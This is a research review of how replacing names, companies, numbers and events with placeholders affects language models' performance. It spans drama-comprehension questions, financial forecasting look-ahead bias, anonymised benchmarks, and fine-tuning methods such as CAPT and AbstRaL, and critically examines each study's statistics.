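A newer paper, *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (Kang, Gong and colleagues, 2026), tests models with questions about *Empresses in the Palace*, a Chinese drama in which characters often disguise attacks as politeness. In one scene, a consort congratulates a rival on becoming pregnant so quickly. Everyone present knows that the Emperor has hardly visited the rival, so the consort is hinting that the child isn't his. The models had to choose what a speaker really meant, what a listener privately concluded, or whether a remark was sincere.

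Kang and colleagues renamed every character in two ways, keeping their ranks and relationships and the rest of the dialogue. Two language models checked that the meaning had not changed, and the researchers removed 17 questions that depended on a name or had unresolved problems. This left 508 questions, with the same correct answers in all versions.

| Model | Original names | First renaming | Second renaming | Average change (points) |
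| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 67.91% | 58.07% | 58.27% | −9.74 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 56.50% | 52.36% | 52.95% | −3.84 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.81% | 56.69% | 59.84% | −3.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.22% | 32.09% | 32.87% | −3.74 |
| Qwen3-8B, specially trained | 63.39% | 64.17% | 63.98% | +0.69 |

Qwen3.8-Max lost nearly 10 points under both renamings, enough to fall behind the much smaller trained model. The other losses are less certain. DeepSeek's two renamed scores differ by 3.2 points, almost as much as its average drop. All the models answered with extended reasoning switched off, so the results don't show whether it would have helped.

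These losses are better evidence that names matter than the overall gap in MemoReason is, because the numbers and answers stayed the same. But they may understate how much a model relies on memory, since a model that knows the drama could still recognise the plot and dialogue.

The trained model kept its score when the characters were renamed, although it hadn't trained on renamed examples. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 338 explanations based on an expert's commentary on the drama, then rewarded it for correct answers and for judging whether a speaker's feelings matched the words and which listeners understood the real meaning. This may have taught it to rely on the dialogue and relationships, which stay the same when the names change. It may also have learned about this drama. The researchers kept the training episodes separate from those in a hidden test set, but the renaming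 test used the public questions, which may include scenes from the training episodes. Renaming the characters in a drama the model hadn't trained on would help distinguish between these explanations.

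## Anonymised company news and exam questions

A model that has memorised a company's history can seem to predict its share price from an old headline, just as one that has memorised a television drama can answer questions about a scene without following the dialogue. This is a problem for financial researchers, who usually test forecasting methods on past news because they can check the results at once. If the news predates the end of a model's training data, that data may include what happened next.

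*Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (Glasserman and Lin, 2023) distinguishes two ways a company's name can distort a model's reading of a text. Look-ahead bias comes from training data about what happened after the text was written, and distraction comes from general knowledge of the company. For example, the headline "Google to announce 2019 Q3 earnings tomorrow" is neither good nor bad news. A model may label it bad because its training data included the poor earnings that followed, which is look-ahead bias, or good because its training data showed only that Google did well in 2019, which is distraction. Removing the name from the headline removes the basis for both errors.

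They define look-ahead bias as only knowledge of what happened immediately after the news, so it always makes a method look better than it is. Distraction can help or hurt, and it can affect headlines newer than the training data.

### Trading on headlines without names

Glasserman and Lin tested GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, whose training data ended in September 2021. They used about 129,000 headlines collected from the web and 182,000 Thomson Reuters headlines about large companies in the S&P 500. The model judged whether each headline was good or bad for the company's share price. A simulated trader then bought shares in companies with good news, bet against those with bad news, and held each position for one day. The researchers then replaced each company's name and best-known products with "Blahblahblah" and repeated the test.

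The table gives the average daily return in basis points, which are hundredths of a percentage point.

| Headlines | Period | Real names | Names hidden | *p*-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web | Within the training data | 25.08 | 30.97 | 0.066 |
| Thomson Reuters | Within the training data | 10.74 | 13.84 | 0.017 |
| Web | After the training data | 16.32 | 11.09 | 0.23 |
| Thomson Reuters | After the training data | 6.07 | 12.23 | 0.064 |

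Hiding the names raised returns in the period when memory should have helped most. (The paper gives the Thomson Reuters gain as 4.37 basis points, but that is the difference between the standard deviations. The averages differ by 3.10 basis points.) Glasserman and Lin conclude that distraction lowered returns more than look-ahead bias raised them.

One headline reported that Pfizer would buy Allergan for $160 billion. GPT-3.5 classified this as bad news for Allergan when the name was shown, but as good news when it was hidden. The shares rose 6% at first, but the deal collapsed six months later, and the model may have memorised the collapse. This counts as distraction here because the collapse doesn't concern the day of the trade, though most people would call it knowledge of the future.

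The researchers also blame overconfidence, since the model lost heavily on some trades that it would not have made without the name. Their figures for Thomson Reuters suggest a less dramatic explanation. Of all headlines, 5.17% led to a correct trade that the model made only when it saw the name, and 4.99% led to a wrong one. The correct trades gained 141 basis points on average and the wrong ones lost 138, so together they roughly broke even. The strategy averages its return over the shares it trades, so leaving out break-even trades raises the average even if the model reads the other headlines no better.

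Researchers still use this method, though GPT-3.5 is long out of date. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of trading systems built on language models, mentions a test of whether "blindfolded" models can trade without asset names or dates.

### Separating lost information from removed bias

Hiding a name can also remove information that a careful reader needs. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, give the example of a company that announces 10,000 layoffs. The layoffs suggest deepening trouble if the company is a struggling retailer, but may be a sign of careful cost control if it is a profitable technology company. With the name and number hidden, both announcements become "FIRM_1 announced it will lay off NUMBER_1 employees".

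The difference in predictive power between an original text and its anonymised version therefore combines three effects:

original − anonymised = look-ahead bias + lost information − harm from distraction.

Engelberg and colleagues, who developed an anonymising method called entity neutering, treat the difference as an upper limit on look-ahead bias. Lost information makes this limit higher than necessary, and harmful distraction can make it too low. In Glasserman and Lin's test the difference was negative, although look-ahead bias cannot be negative.

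Wu and colleagues removed the first term by using texts newer than the model's training data. Their 2,488 transcripts, dated November 2023 to December 2024, came from earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with analysts. GPT-4o-mini, whose training data ended in October 2023, estimated from each transcript how likely the credit agency S&P was to downgrade the company within a year. They compared these estimates with the actual downgrades.

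They anonymised the transcripts in two ways. The first used software that tags names, dates and numbers and replaces them with placeholders such as ORG_1. This replaced almost a fifth of the text, including some ordinary words. "Annual report", for example, became "DATE_2 report". The second was entity neutering, in which a language model repeats these steps for up to three rounds:

1. Replace identifying details with placeholders.
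2. Ask another model to guess the company and date. If it fails, stop.
3. Paraphrase the text to remove recognisable wording.
4. Ask for another guess. If it succeeds, start again with stricter instructions.

The table shows how often GPT-4o-mini could still name the company when asked, and how well its scores predicted two outcomes. The third column gives the increase in the chance of a downgrade, in percentage points, for each standard deviation increase in the model's estimate. The fourth gives the equivalent figure for the share price reaction to the call, using a separate score for how positive the call was. Both columns control for other company information, such as size.

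| Transcript | Company named | Downgrade | Share price reaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | – | 6.1 | 2.49 |
| Placeholders | 66.9% | 4.7 | 2.33 |
| Neutered | 9.0% | 4.9 | 2.33 |

Anonymising weakened the downgrade forecasts by 20% to 23% and the share price forecasts by about 6%. Look-ahead bias can't explain this, because the model's training ended before any of these events.

To check whether the anonymised version contained anything the original lacked, Wu and colleagues wrote its score as

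*A* = *ρR* + *u*,

where *R* is the score from the original, *ρ* is the correlation between the two and *u* is whatever anonymising added. Both scores have a standard deviation of 1. If *u* is only noise, *A* should predict *ρ* times as strongly as *R* by itself, and should add nothing once *R* is known. With *ρ* at 0.907, the expected effect is 0.907 × 6.1, or about 5.5 points. The observed effects were somewhat lower, though the formula ignores the adjustment for other company information. With both scores in the same regression, the original's effect was 7.3 points and the placeholder version's was −1.2, which is indistinguishable from zero.

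### How much bias was there to remove?

Wu and colleagues also looked for look-ahead bias directly by adding calls from the year before the training data ended. If the model remembered later downgrades, its scores should predict better for these older calls. They represent this as

*S*′ = *S* + *γPε*.

Here *S* is the score the model would give without remembering the outcome, *P* is 1 for older calls and 0 for newer ones, *ε* is the part of the outcome that the text can't predict, and *γ* is how much of that part the model remembers. If *γ* is positive, the scores predict outcomes better for the older calls.

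They found no such improvement. The effect of the original score was 0.5 points smaller for the older calls, and the anonymised versions showed similar differences. But the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about −3.7 to 2.7 points, so the test could have missed a look-ahead bias as large as the 1.2 to 1.4 points of lost information. Many of the older calls also had outcomes that fell partly after the training data ended. A version with a three-month horizon, which mostly avoids this problem, showed no improvement either.

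The test didn't work for share prices, because the scores predicted significantly worse in the older period, which the framework doesn't allow for. The relationship between tone and returns had probably changed. *Discussion* (2026), a set of slides about another paper, reports clearer evidence of bias. In that paper, a model's reading of stock news predicted returns better when the news was more likely to have been in its training data. A one-standard-deviation increase in that likelihood strengthened the effect by about 32%, and the pattern disappeared for news published after the training data ended.

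So look-ahead bias does occur, but a drop in accuracy after anonymising doesn't measure it. The harmful distraction that Glasserman and Lin found doesn't seem to be general. When Wu and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini on 52,716 headlines published after its training, the original headlines predicted returns slightly better than the anonymised ones.

### What the model lost

ORG_1 shows an entity's type, unlike the undefined placeholders in relation extraction, so some other information must be missing here. To find it, Wu and colleagues left one kind of entity in place and replaced the rest. Keeping only the numbers and dates, or only the people and organisations, raised the effect on downgrades from 4.7 to 5.8 points. Keeping only places raised it to 4.9. Names and numbers each recovered about four fifths of the loss alone, so they must largely supply the same information. A model can infer roughly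 how large and how indebted a company is from either its name or its figures.

The researchers then asked GPT-4o-mini to rate each company on ten criteria that S&P uses and to quote a passage to support each rating. The model often quoted a different passage after anonymisation. For competitive position, only 34% of the original ratings still rested on the same quotation once the software had inserted placeholders. The model also rated the anonymised versions as riskier on average on most criteria, and it could rate a company differently even when it quoted the same passage. Wu and colleagues built scores that changed only the evidence or only the reading of it, and used them to attribute about 41% of the loss to different evidence and 59% to different readings of the same evidence.

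They also propose a way to find the worst-affected documents without waiting for outcomes. The anonymisation gap is

|*A*/*ρ* − *R*|.

If a transcript's original score is 1.0, its anonymised score is 0.45 and *ρ* is 0.9, the gap is |0.45/0.9 − 1.0| = 0.5. When the gap was one standard deviation larger, the anonymised score predicted downgrades 37% less strongly with placeholders and 24% less strongly with neutering. But for texts in the training data, a large gap could also mean that the original score was biased.

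The problem also affected o3-mini, which reasons before answering and is more capable than GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The effect for o3-mini fell from 7.0 to 4.6 points with placeholders, the largest loss of the three models tested.

### Recognising a company without its name

The two anonymised versions lost almost the same amount of predictive power, even though GPT-4o-mini could name the company in two thirds of the texts in one set and a tenth in the other. So a model that can identify a company when asked doesn't necessarily use that knowledge when scoring the text. Neutering's low rate may also understate how many companies a stronger model could recognise, because GPT-4o-mini did both the rewriting and the final guessing, and the procedure keeps rewriting a text until a guess fails.

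Greve and Sablica (2025), in *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus*, show that a model may need only a few details to identify an anonymised company. They hid the company and its executives in the opening of a 2015 earnings call, but left in a mention of a "Financial Analyst Day" on May 6 in New York. Many models could still tell that the company was the chipmaker AMD, which these details identify in combination but not individually.

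Their method breaks up such combinations. It divides the transcripts into passages, finds two with similar meanings from different companies, and swaps some of their names for names of the same type. They applied it to 35 calls from early 2018, swapping the names of organisations and products. Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the company in 93.4% of the affected passages before the swap and 60.2% afterwards. For GPT-4o, the rate fell from 88.8% to 56.4%.

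These figures cover only the passages that were changed, about 4% of the total. The method ran out of suitable pairs after 30 to 40 swaps, so most of each call stayed as recognisable as before. After a swap between Cadence and Synopsys, two rival makers of chip-design software, both models attributed each passage to the other company. This hides the true source, but a model could apply what it remembers about the wrong company. Greve and Sablica didn't test whether forecasts from the swapped texts were any good.

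Newer models still often recognise anonymised companies. Efe, Sapra and Ahmed (2026), in *Do Earnings Calls Help Predict Financial Restatements?*, studied 109 calls held before a company had to correct its published accounts, each paired with two calls from similar companies that made no correction. They hid the names of companies and people, but a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 still gave the exact stock symbol for 66% of the 327 transcripts. Wu and colleagues cite a similar finding by Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu that models reconstruct names and dates from the surrounding text.

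Efe and colleagues then measured how often the model gave a higher risk score to the company that later corrected its accounts than to its counterparts. Guessing would score 0.5. The model scored 0.665 with the masked transcript and 0.651 with only the company's name and the date. A simple statistical model that used public facts such as size, revenue and industry also scored 0.651.

The name-only and transcript scores could be similar for different reasons, so the transcript may still have added something. Adding the transcript score to the public facts and the name-only score improved the result by 0.060, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.13. But that gain might come from memory, because Qwen3.5 appeared in 2026, after the corrections, and could recognise most of the companies.

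A company's name can give a model legitimate evidence for a forecast. In a forecast from 2024, a model may reasonably use the fact that a retailer was struggling, which an investor would have known at the time, but not the bankruptcy that followed. Hiding the name removes both facts, or neither if the model recognises the company anyway. Testing on texts from after the training data lets the model use what was known at the time without knowing the outcome, but there are few such texts for a new model.

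### When hiding the company makes no difference

In *Multidimensional Views Behind Target-Price Revisions*, Kim and Lim (2026) found almost no effect from masking. They used 41,640 analyst reports from one brokerage, each with a target price, the analyst's estimate of what the shares should be worth. A recent Qwen model rated each report from −3 to +3 on ten questions, such as whether the analyst expected profits to grow. A statistical model then used the ratings to tell reports that raised the target price from those that cut it.

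On the same scale, where 0.5 is guessing, the ratings scored 0.860 with nothing hidden, with only the company hidden and with only the target price hidden, and 0.859 with both hidden. This is probably because the model only had to report an opinion the analyst had already written down, whereas in the downgrade study it had to form its own view of what executives said about their company. Kim and Lim also left in the other financial figures, and Wu and colleagues recovered most of the loss by keeping such figures.

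The result doesn't prove that the model didn't use the company's identity, since Kim and Lim didn't check whether it could still recognise the companies. They also compared the four versions only on the price change announced in the same report, and used only the fully masked reports for the harder task of predicting the next change.

### Exam questions with the names removed

Protecting people's privacy is another reason for hospitals and law firms to hide names before they send a text to a model. To see how this affects performance, Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, tested five models from 2024 on questions from eleven benchmarks, with and without names. Software replaced each name with a numbered placeholder such as LOC-1, and another program put the original names back into the answers before scoring.

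The table shows three of the benchmarks. MedQA contains medical exam questions, MuSR contains long invented stories such as murder mysteries, and RGB contains questions about accompanying documents.

| Model | MedQA | MuSR | RGB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.88 → 0.83 | 0.70 → 0.70 | 0.80 → 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.87 → 0.83 | 0.75 → 0.73 | 0.82 → 0.38 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.94 → 0.87 | 0.62 → 0.59 | 0.63 → 0.39 |
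| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.91 → 0.88 | 0.63 → 0.62 | 0.69 → 0.34 |
| Teuken-7B | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.52 → 0.54 | 0.53 → 0.31 |

MuSR scores hardly changed, although its stories mention names 67 times on average. In an invented murder mystery, a suspect's name is only a way of telling people apart, and a numbered label does that just as well. When the researchers gave every name of the same type the same label, GPT-4o mini's score fell to 0.58, and when they blanked out all the names it fell to 0.52. (The paper gives its score on the original stories as 0.70 in one place and 0.73 in another.)

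The collapse on RGB is harder to explain. Deußer and colleagues think that placeholders prevent a model from combining information across documents. Yet in *SynthWorlds*, models given all the necessary documents did at least as well with invented names as with real ones, so the loss of familiar names is unlikely to be the whole cause. An RGB question and its documents contain about 35 different entities. The software finds roughly 91% of names, so it would miss about three of them. A model might also lose the point by copying a label slightly wrong, because the software couldn't turn it back into a name.

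Telling GPT-4o mini that the text was anonymised made no consistent difference on any of the three benchmarks. The researchers tried a short notice and a longer one, and in both they asked the model to answer as well as it could. Neither notice contained any of the missing information, unlike the lists of similar entities that Wang and colleagues used to define their placeholders.

Deußer and colleagues also conclude that more capable models depend more on names, since Qwen2.5-72B lost 6.9 points on average across the eleven benchmarks and Teuken-7B lost only 2.3. But Teuken's original average was much lower, so Qwen lost about 10% of its original average and Teuken about 8%. More than half of each loss came from RGB.

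### Questions that no longer have an answer

Some of the rewritten questions are impossible to answer. One question was about what happened to the euro when its price changed from $1.36 to $1.40. The software replaced both prices with labels, so nobody could tell whether the euro had risen or fallen. GPT-4o mini answered that it had fallen, and the benchmark counted this as an error.

In a MedQA question about a man with infertility and a history of lung infections, the software replaced three of the four answer options with labels. It also changed "his wife" to "Azalea Kahler". The model chose the one option that was not replaced. The paper counts this answer as correct, although its answer key gives a different letter.

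The scoring also missed a correct answer to a question about the weight of a Mars rover. The model chose the right option before and after anonymising, but got credit only after, when it wrote the letter without the full text. Such scoring problems make small differences, such as the drop of 3 to 7 points on MedQA, hard to interpret.

A careful reader can still answer a question about solar eclipses that Deußer and colleagues present as another case in which the answer became impossible to identify. The correct option, "the Moon blocks the Earth from the Sun", became "the Moon blocks the LOC-1 from the LOC-2". The Moon comes between the other two bodies whichever label means the Earth, and no other option describes a solar eclipse under either reading. The model's mistake on this question, unlike its mistake about the euro, is therefore evidence that it has difficulty with placeholders.

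On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, four of the five models improved without names. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 0.70 to 0.78. Deußer and colleagues suggest that the names had reminded the models of false claims, which would make them spurious cues, but they didn't test this. In one TruthfulQA question, however, the name was essential. GPT-4o mini correctly named the United Kingdom when asked which country in Europe has the most Nobel laureates in science. When a label replaced "Europe", the question could have been about any continent, and the model answered with a made-up label.

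## Logic and causal problems rewritten with letters for fine-tuning

Replacing "Europe" with a label can make a factual question unanswerable. But labels shouldn't, in principle, make a self-contained logic problem harder, because the problem states every fact a solver needs. They could also keep a model from answering from general knowledge. Gui and Ji (2025) introduce a method called CAPT in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*. They replace the content of logic and causal problems with random letters and fine-tune a small model on the result.

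### From events to letters

CAPT replaces whole events as well as names. "Alarm" names a thing, while "the husband sets the alarm" is an event that may or may not happen, and a model can have misleading associations with either. The method has four steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini lists the events in a problem. For each one it writes a neutral label, a description of the event happening and a description of it not happening. Two or three examples, corrected by people, show it where one event ends and another begins.
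2. It replaces every mention of an event with a numbered symbol. A program checks the result and repeats the step if any event is left over.
3. The program gives each symbol a random capital letter.
4. The researchers fine-tune Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on the rewritten problems. It learns to produce either the answer alone or a worked solution as well.

Here is a slightly reworded problem from CLadder, a collection of yes-or-no questions about cause and effect.

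| Original | With letters |
| --- | --- |
| The husband directly affects the wife and the alarm clock. | K directly affects D and R. |
| The wife directly affects the alarm clock. | D directly affects R. |
| If the husband doesn't set the alarm, it rings 42% of the time. | If K = 0, then R = 1 in 42% of cases. |
| If he sets it, it rings 51% of the time. | If K = 1, then R = 1 in 51% of cases. |
| Does setting the alarm make it more likely to ring? | Does K = 1 make R = 1 more likely? |

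The solution is the same in both versions. Nothing in the problem affects K, so the observed percentages directly give the effect of setting it by hand:

P(R=1|do(K=1)) − P(R=1|do(K=0)) = 0.51 − 0.42 = 0.09.

The difference is positive, so the answer is yes.

Gui and Ji's other test, PrOntoQA, consists of logic problems. In one, every tabby is a cat, every cat is a feline, every feline is a carnivore, every carnivore is a mammal, and mammals are furry. The model must decide whether Wren, a tabby, is furry. For this test, Gui and Ji replace every noun and adjective with a letter.

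### The causal diagram

Gui and Ji justify the method with a diagram of how a problem comes about:

*E* → *X* ← *S* → *Y*.

*X* is the text of the problem and *Y* is the solution. *E* stands for the events, such as husbands setting alarms, and *S* for the logical structure, such as what affects what. Both shape the text, but only the structure determines the answer. The diagram leads to

P(*Y*|*X*) = Σ P(*Y*|*s*) P(*s*|*X*) P(*e*|*X*,*s*),

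where the sum runs over all possible events *e* and structures *s*. Gui and Ji blame the last factor for letting the events influence the answer.

That can't be right as it stands. For any given structure, the probabilities P(*e*|*X*,*s*) add up to 1, so the last factor drops out and leaves Σ P(*Y*|*s*) P(*s*|*X*), the same formula that Gui and Ji derive for CAPT's supposedly unbiased prediction. An ideal predictor would therefore have no bias to remove. A real model may be biased because people mostly write about plausible situations, so particular events and answers occur together in its training data. A model that can't work out the structure can then guess from the events. Gui and Ji represent these learned associations with an additional variable, and replacing the events with letters is meant to cut its influence.

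The letters have to be assigned at random. If the first event were always A and the last always C, a model might learn that C is usually the outcome. Hermann and colleagues reshuffled their numbered markers for the same reason. When Gui and Ji assigned the letters in alphabetical order, the model learned faster at first but ended up significantly less accurate.

### Logic problems that contradict common sense

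The researchers trained the model only on ordinary problems. They tested it on ordinary problems, problems where swapped events made the facts contradict common sense (for example, every tabby is a snake), and problems with meaningless strings such as "xvua". The table gives accuracy on PrOntoQA without CAPT, then with it. "All" means 90% of the available data.

| Training examples | Ordinary | Contradict common sense | Meaningless strings |
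| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100, answers only | 99.75 → 89.00 | 61.50 → 83.75 | 71.25 → 88.75 |
| 100, chain of thought | 99.50 → 87.50 | 70.75 → 82.50 | 79.00 → 81.00 |
| 200, answers only | 100.00 → 92.75 | 62.50 → 86.75 | 70.50 → 90.50 |
| 200, chain of thought | 100.00 → 95.00 | 75.00 → 88.50 | 80.25 → 92.00 |
| All, answers only | 100.00 → 99.25 | 58.00 → 91.50 | 77.25 → 95.50 |
| All, chain of thought | 100.00 → 99.50 | 74.00 → 93.00 | 83.75 → 96.75 |

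More training on answers helped with the problems that contradict common sense only with CAPT. Without it, the model scored 61.50% after 100 examples and 58.00% after the full set (guessing would score 50%). This makes sense, because a model can say that a tabby is furry without reading the facts, and ordinary training problems never penalise it for this.

The method lowers accuracy on ordinary problems. With 100 or 200 training examples, accuracy on PrOntoQA drops by 5 to 12 points. Gui and Ji write that the drops are consistently within 3%, but this is true only for full training and for CLadder, although they promote the method in their abstract for its results with 100 examples. Some of the lost accuracy probably came from general knowledge about cats rather than from reasoning.

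### Letters in the test problems

CAPT also rewrites every test problem before giving it to the fine-tuned model. Because the model is never tested on misleading names, its scores don't show that it could reason correctly despite them. The gains come from the whole procedure, including GPT-4o-mini's work. Measuring the effect of each part would require testing the fine-tuned model on the original wording and the model without fine-tuning on the versions with letters.

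Other results in the paper suggest that rewriting the test problems to remove misleading meanings may by itself raise accuracy by 11 to 17 points. Without any fine-tuning or chain of thought, GPT-4o scored 67.00% on the problems that contradict common sense and 78.25% on those with meaningless strings. GPT-4o-mini scored 61.25% and 78.00%.

But CAPT also raised accuracy on the meaningless strings, by 17.5 points with 100 answer-only examples, even though they had no misleading meaning to remove. Either training on letters taught the model to follow the structure, or it did better because the test problems looked like its training problems.

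If the rewriting were perfect, problems that contradict common sense would look just like ordinary ones once rewritten with letters, and the model should do equally well on both. After full training with chain of thought, it scored 93.00% on one kind and 99.50% on the other. The gap may arise because GPT-4o-mini makes more mistakes when it marks events in strange sentences, or because the two sets differ in structure.

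A 2026 competition on syllogisms measured how much a model's judgement of an argument depends on its content. One entry, *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), reports that turning the input into an abstract structure substantially reduced this dependence without heavy fine-tuning. In another, *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), models trained with symbolic examples consistently did better than models trained without them.

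### Causal problems and a shortcut that letters preserve

CAPT gave no advantage on CLadder after full training with chain of thought. On problems that contradict common sense, accuracy was 95.67% without CAPT and 94.62% with it. There was apparently little bias to remove, since GPT-4o with chain of thought did about as well on these problems (71.15%) as on ordinary ones (70.00%).

CAPT helped when the model had only 100 worked solutions to learn from. Accuracy rose from 68.85% to 77.98% on problems that contradict common sense, and almost as much on ordinary problems, from 67.98% to 75.96%. Protection from misleading events can't explain the gain on ordinary problems. A more likely reason is that GPT-4o-mini had already done part of the work by turning phrases like "husbands that don't set the alarm" into K = 0. With 200 answer-only examples, CAPT lowered accuracy on the problems that contradict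 common sense, from 68.85% to 63.75%.

High scores on CLadder may not require causal reasoning. A program generates its questions from templates, and Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, found that patterns in the templates reveal many of the answers. In the alarm problem, the answer follows from two facts: the second percentage is larger than the first, and the question asks about an increase. This rule solves nearly all questions of that type, even when the problem gives up to seven probabilities. It would still work after letters replace the husband and the alarm, because the percentages and the word "increase" stay in place.

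Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple statistical method that combines many decision trees, on superficial features of the questions, and it answered 87% correctly. They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, which is the same size as Gui and Ji's model, on CLadder questions in their original wording. Its accuracy rose from 52.1% to over 80% after 2,000 examples and over 94% after 16,000. Three other models, one of them ten times larger, improved at about the same rate, which suggests that they were all learning the templates.

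The researchers also tested leading models on CounterBench, a separate set of causal questions. The models scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, about the same as guessing, though many recent reasoning models exceed 90% on CLadder. However, the random forest trained on CLadder, a simple pattern matcher, scored 79.1% on CounterBench, so CounterBench may have flaws of its own.

### Newer models without the familiar words

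CAPT's experiments used one small model from 2024. In *Caliper*, Yu and Zhou (2026) tested 14 models, up to DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max, on causal questions with and without their familiar words. In CLadder, they replaced variable names, so "smoking" became X₁ and "cancer" became X₂. In CRASS and e-CARE, they replaced every noun because these tests of everyday causal reasoning have no list of variables. They also tested DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering. The table shows how many points accuracy fell.

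| Questions | Small models (3.8 to 14 billion parameters) | Nine large models | DeepSeek-R1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLadder, effects of interventions | 7.6 | 6.7 | 3.2 |
| CRASS | 27.0 | 29.6 | 15.7 |
| e-CARE | 11.1 | 18.1 | 15.1 |

The drops on CRASS and e-CARE don't support Yu and Zhou's conclusion that the models show little evidence of causal reasoning once the familiar words are gone, because the nouns in everyday questions carry information. We can tell whether a man would have fallen ill if he had drunk water instead of poison, but not whether an X₁ would have if it had drunk X₃ instead of X₂. In e-CARE, the share of correct answers that became wrong rose from 20.9% when the software replaced at most two nouns to 36.9% when it replaced eight or more, as one would expect if the missing information were the cause.

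CLadder is a fairer test because its questions state the relevant probabilities. But the software sometimes replaced terms inconsistently, so the question no longer matched those probabilities. In one example, the facts concern people who "drink coffee", while the question asks whether "X₂ coffee" makes something more likely, because the software replaced "drinking" but not "drink". In another, as printed, freckles are X₃ in the facts and X₂ in the question, so the question asks about the wrong thing.

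The drop in accuracy depended on the topic, which is better evidence that the models used prior knowledge. Among the small models, accuracy fell by an average of 21.3 points on questions about vaccines and 12.1 on smoking, but rose by 8.8 on water. The changes varied a lot between models.

Yu and Zhou also point out that the drop almost disappeared on CLadder questions that already used made-up words. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because two of the five small models gave almost the same answer to every such question and the other three scored close to chance, so their accuracy had little room to fall. The comparison between types of question has the same problem, because on questions about simple observations the small models averaged 50.8% with the original words and 51.2% without them.

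Most of these results also come from models that had to answer immediately. DeepSeek-R1's smaller drops suggest that reasoning helps, although about 20% of its outputs contained no usable answer. In Gui and Ji's tests, GPT-4o with chain of thought did no worse on CLadder with meaningless strings (72.36%) than with ordinary words (70.00%). So the drop in *Caliper* may be largely due to models being unable to write out the calculation.

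### Training on both wordings

*Vernier* (Yu, 2026), a follow-up by one of the same researchers, includes a check that CAPT lacks. Yu fine-tuned models on 1,500 CLadder problems in both the original wording and a version with placeholders, then tested them on 200 other problems in each wording. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 62.5% to 86.8% on the original wording and from 54.5% to 89.3% on the placeholder version, so the model could handle familiar words without anyone rewriting them first.

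The gap between the two versions was 8.0 points before training and 9.5 after training on the original wording alone, an increase that could easily be chance with only 200 problems. Training on both wordings reduced the gap to 1.0. Yu's full method also penalises the model for giving different answers to the two versions, but this penalty added little. On larger samples of CLadder questions, the gap in the untrained models was small enough to be due to chance.

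The effect carried over only partly to other tests. Qwen2.5-7B's gap fell from 34.0 to 24.8 points on CRASS and from 23.0 to 18.8 on e-CARE, while a version twice as large hardly improved on e-CARE. Closing the gap completely on e-CARE would be suspicious, since some of its questions are impossible to answer without their nouns.

Yu also asked whether placeholders remove information or whether models fail to use it. In Qwen2.5-7B without fine-tuning, copying the internal state from the original problem into the rewritten one, just before the answer, made the two answers agree 97% of the time. Copying the state from an unrelated problem made them agree 68.5% of the time. Yu concludes that the information is still present but the model reads it differently. The experiment alone can't establish this, because the copied state may already contain the answer by that point.

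### Symbols for the numbers in arithmetic

CAPT hides the events in a problem and leaves the numbers visible. Gao, Bosselut and colleagues (2025), in *AbstRaL*, do the opposite with school arithmetic. Their method works as follows:

1. A large model, Llama-3.3-70B, replaces each number with a symbol and records its value, for example in0 = 12 and in1 = 2.
2. The model being trained splits the problem into smaller questions and answers them with equations such as in0 × in1 = out0.
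3. A program extracts the equations.
4. An equation solver puts the numbers back and calculates the answer.

The researchers fine-tuned models on 6,386 rewritten problems from GSM8K's training set, then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries each problem repeatedly and learns from the attempts that earn the highest reward. An attempt earns 2.5 points if its equations give the right answer. It can earn up to 1.5 more for resembling the reference solution:

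*r* = 1.5 × (1 − *d*/*L*).

Here *d* is the fewest symbols that must be inserted, deleted or changed to turn one solution into the other, and *L* is the length of the longer solution. If the reference is in0 × in1 = out0 and the model writes in0 + in1 = out0, one of five symbols is wrong, so the model scores 1.5 × (1 − 1/5) = 1.2 points despite its wrong answer. The formula also penalises some correct solutions, such as in1 × in0 = out0.

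The table gives accuracy on GSM-Symbolic problems with new names and numbers, including versions of the method with one part removed.

| Method | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No further training, eight solved examples in the prompt | 34.0% | 87.7% |
| Reinforcement learning with ordinary numbers | 32.3% | 88.1% |
| AbstRaL | 44.6% | 90.2% |
| AbstRaL without outside tools | 43.6% | 90.0% |
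| AbstRaL without the reward for resemblance | 37.6% | 83.2% |
| AbstRaL without reinforcement learning | 29.6% | 78.5% |
| AbstRaL with equations but no written reasoning | 23.1% | 69.3% |

The equation solver contributed little, since the model lost at most one point when it did every step itself, including the calculations. Reinforcement learning mattered much more. Fine-tuning alone made both models worse, because they often wrote equations that didn't fit the problem. CAPT improved results with fine-tuning alone, but its problems have only two possible answers and a few kinds of structure.

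The larger model's gain in robustness came partly from doing worse on familiar problems. After training, its score on the 100 originals fell from 95.0% to 91.0%, which makes the drop on new versions look smaller. Its score on the whole GSM8K test fell from 91.8% to 89.2%. Gao and colleagues examined 35 GSM8K problems that the model had solved before training but not after, and attributed the errors to small misreadings, such as taking "go up to" to mean "go up by".

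Changing only the names didn't make the problems harder for Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 87.0% on the originals and 87.5% on the renamed versions without further training. AbstRaL scored 86.7% on the renamed problems, so its advantage came on problems with new numbers. It also helped when problems contained a distracting fact, raising the smaller Qwen model's accuracy from 22.7% to 36.5%. Most of that gain disappeared when the training solutions no longer listed the smaller questions or restated the relevant facts.

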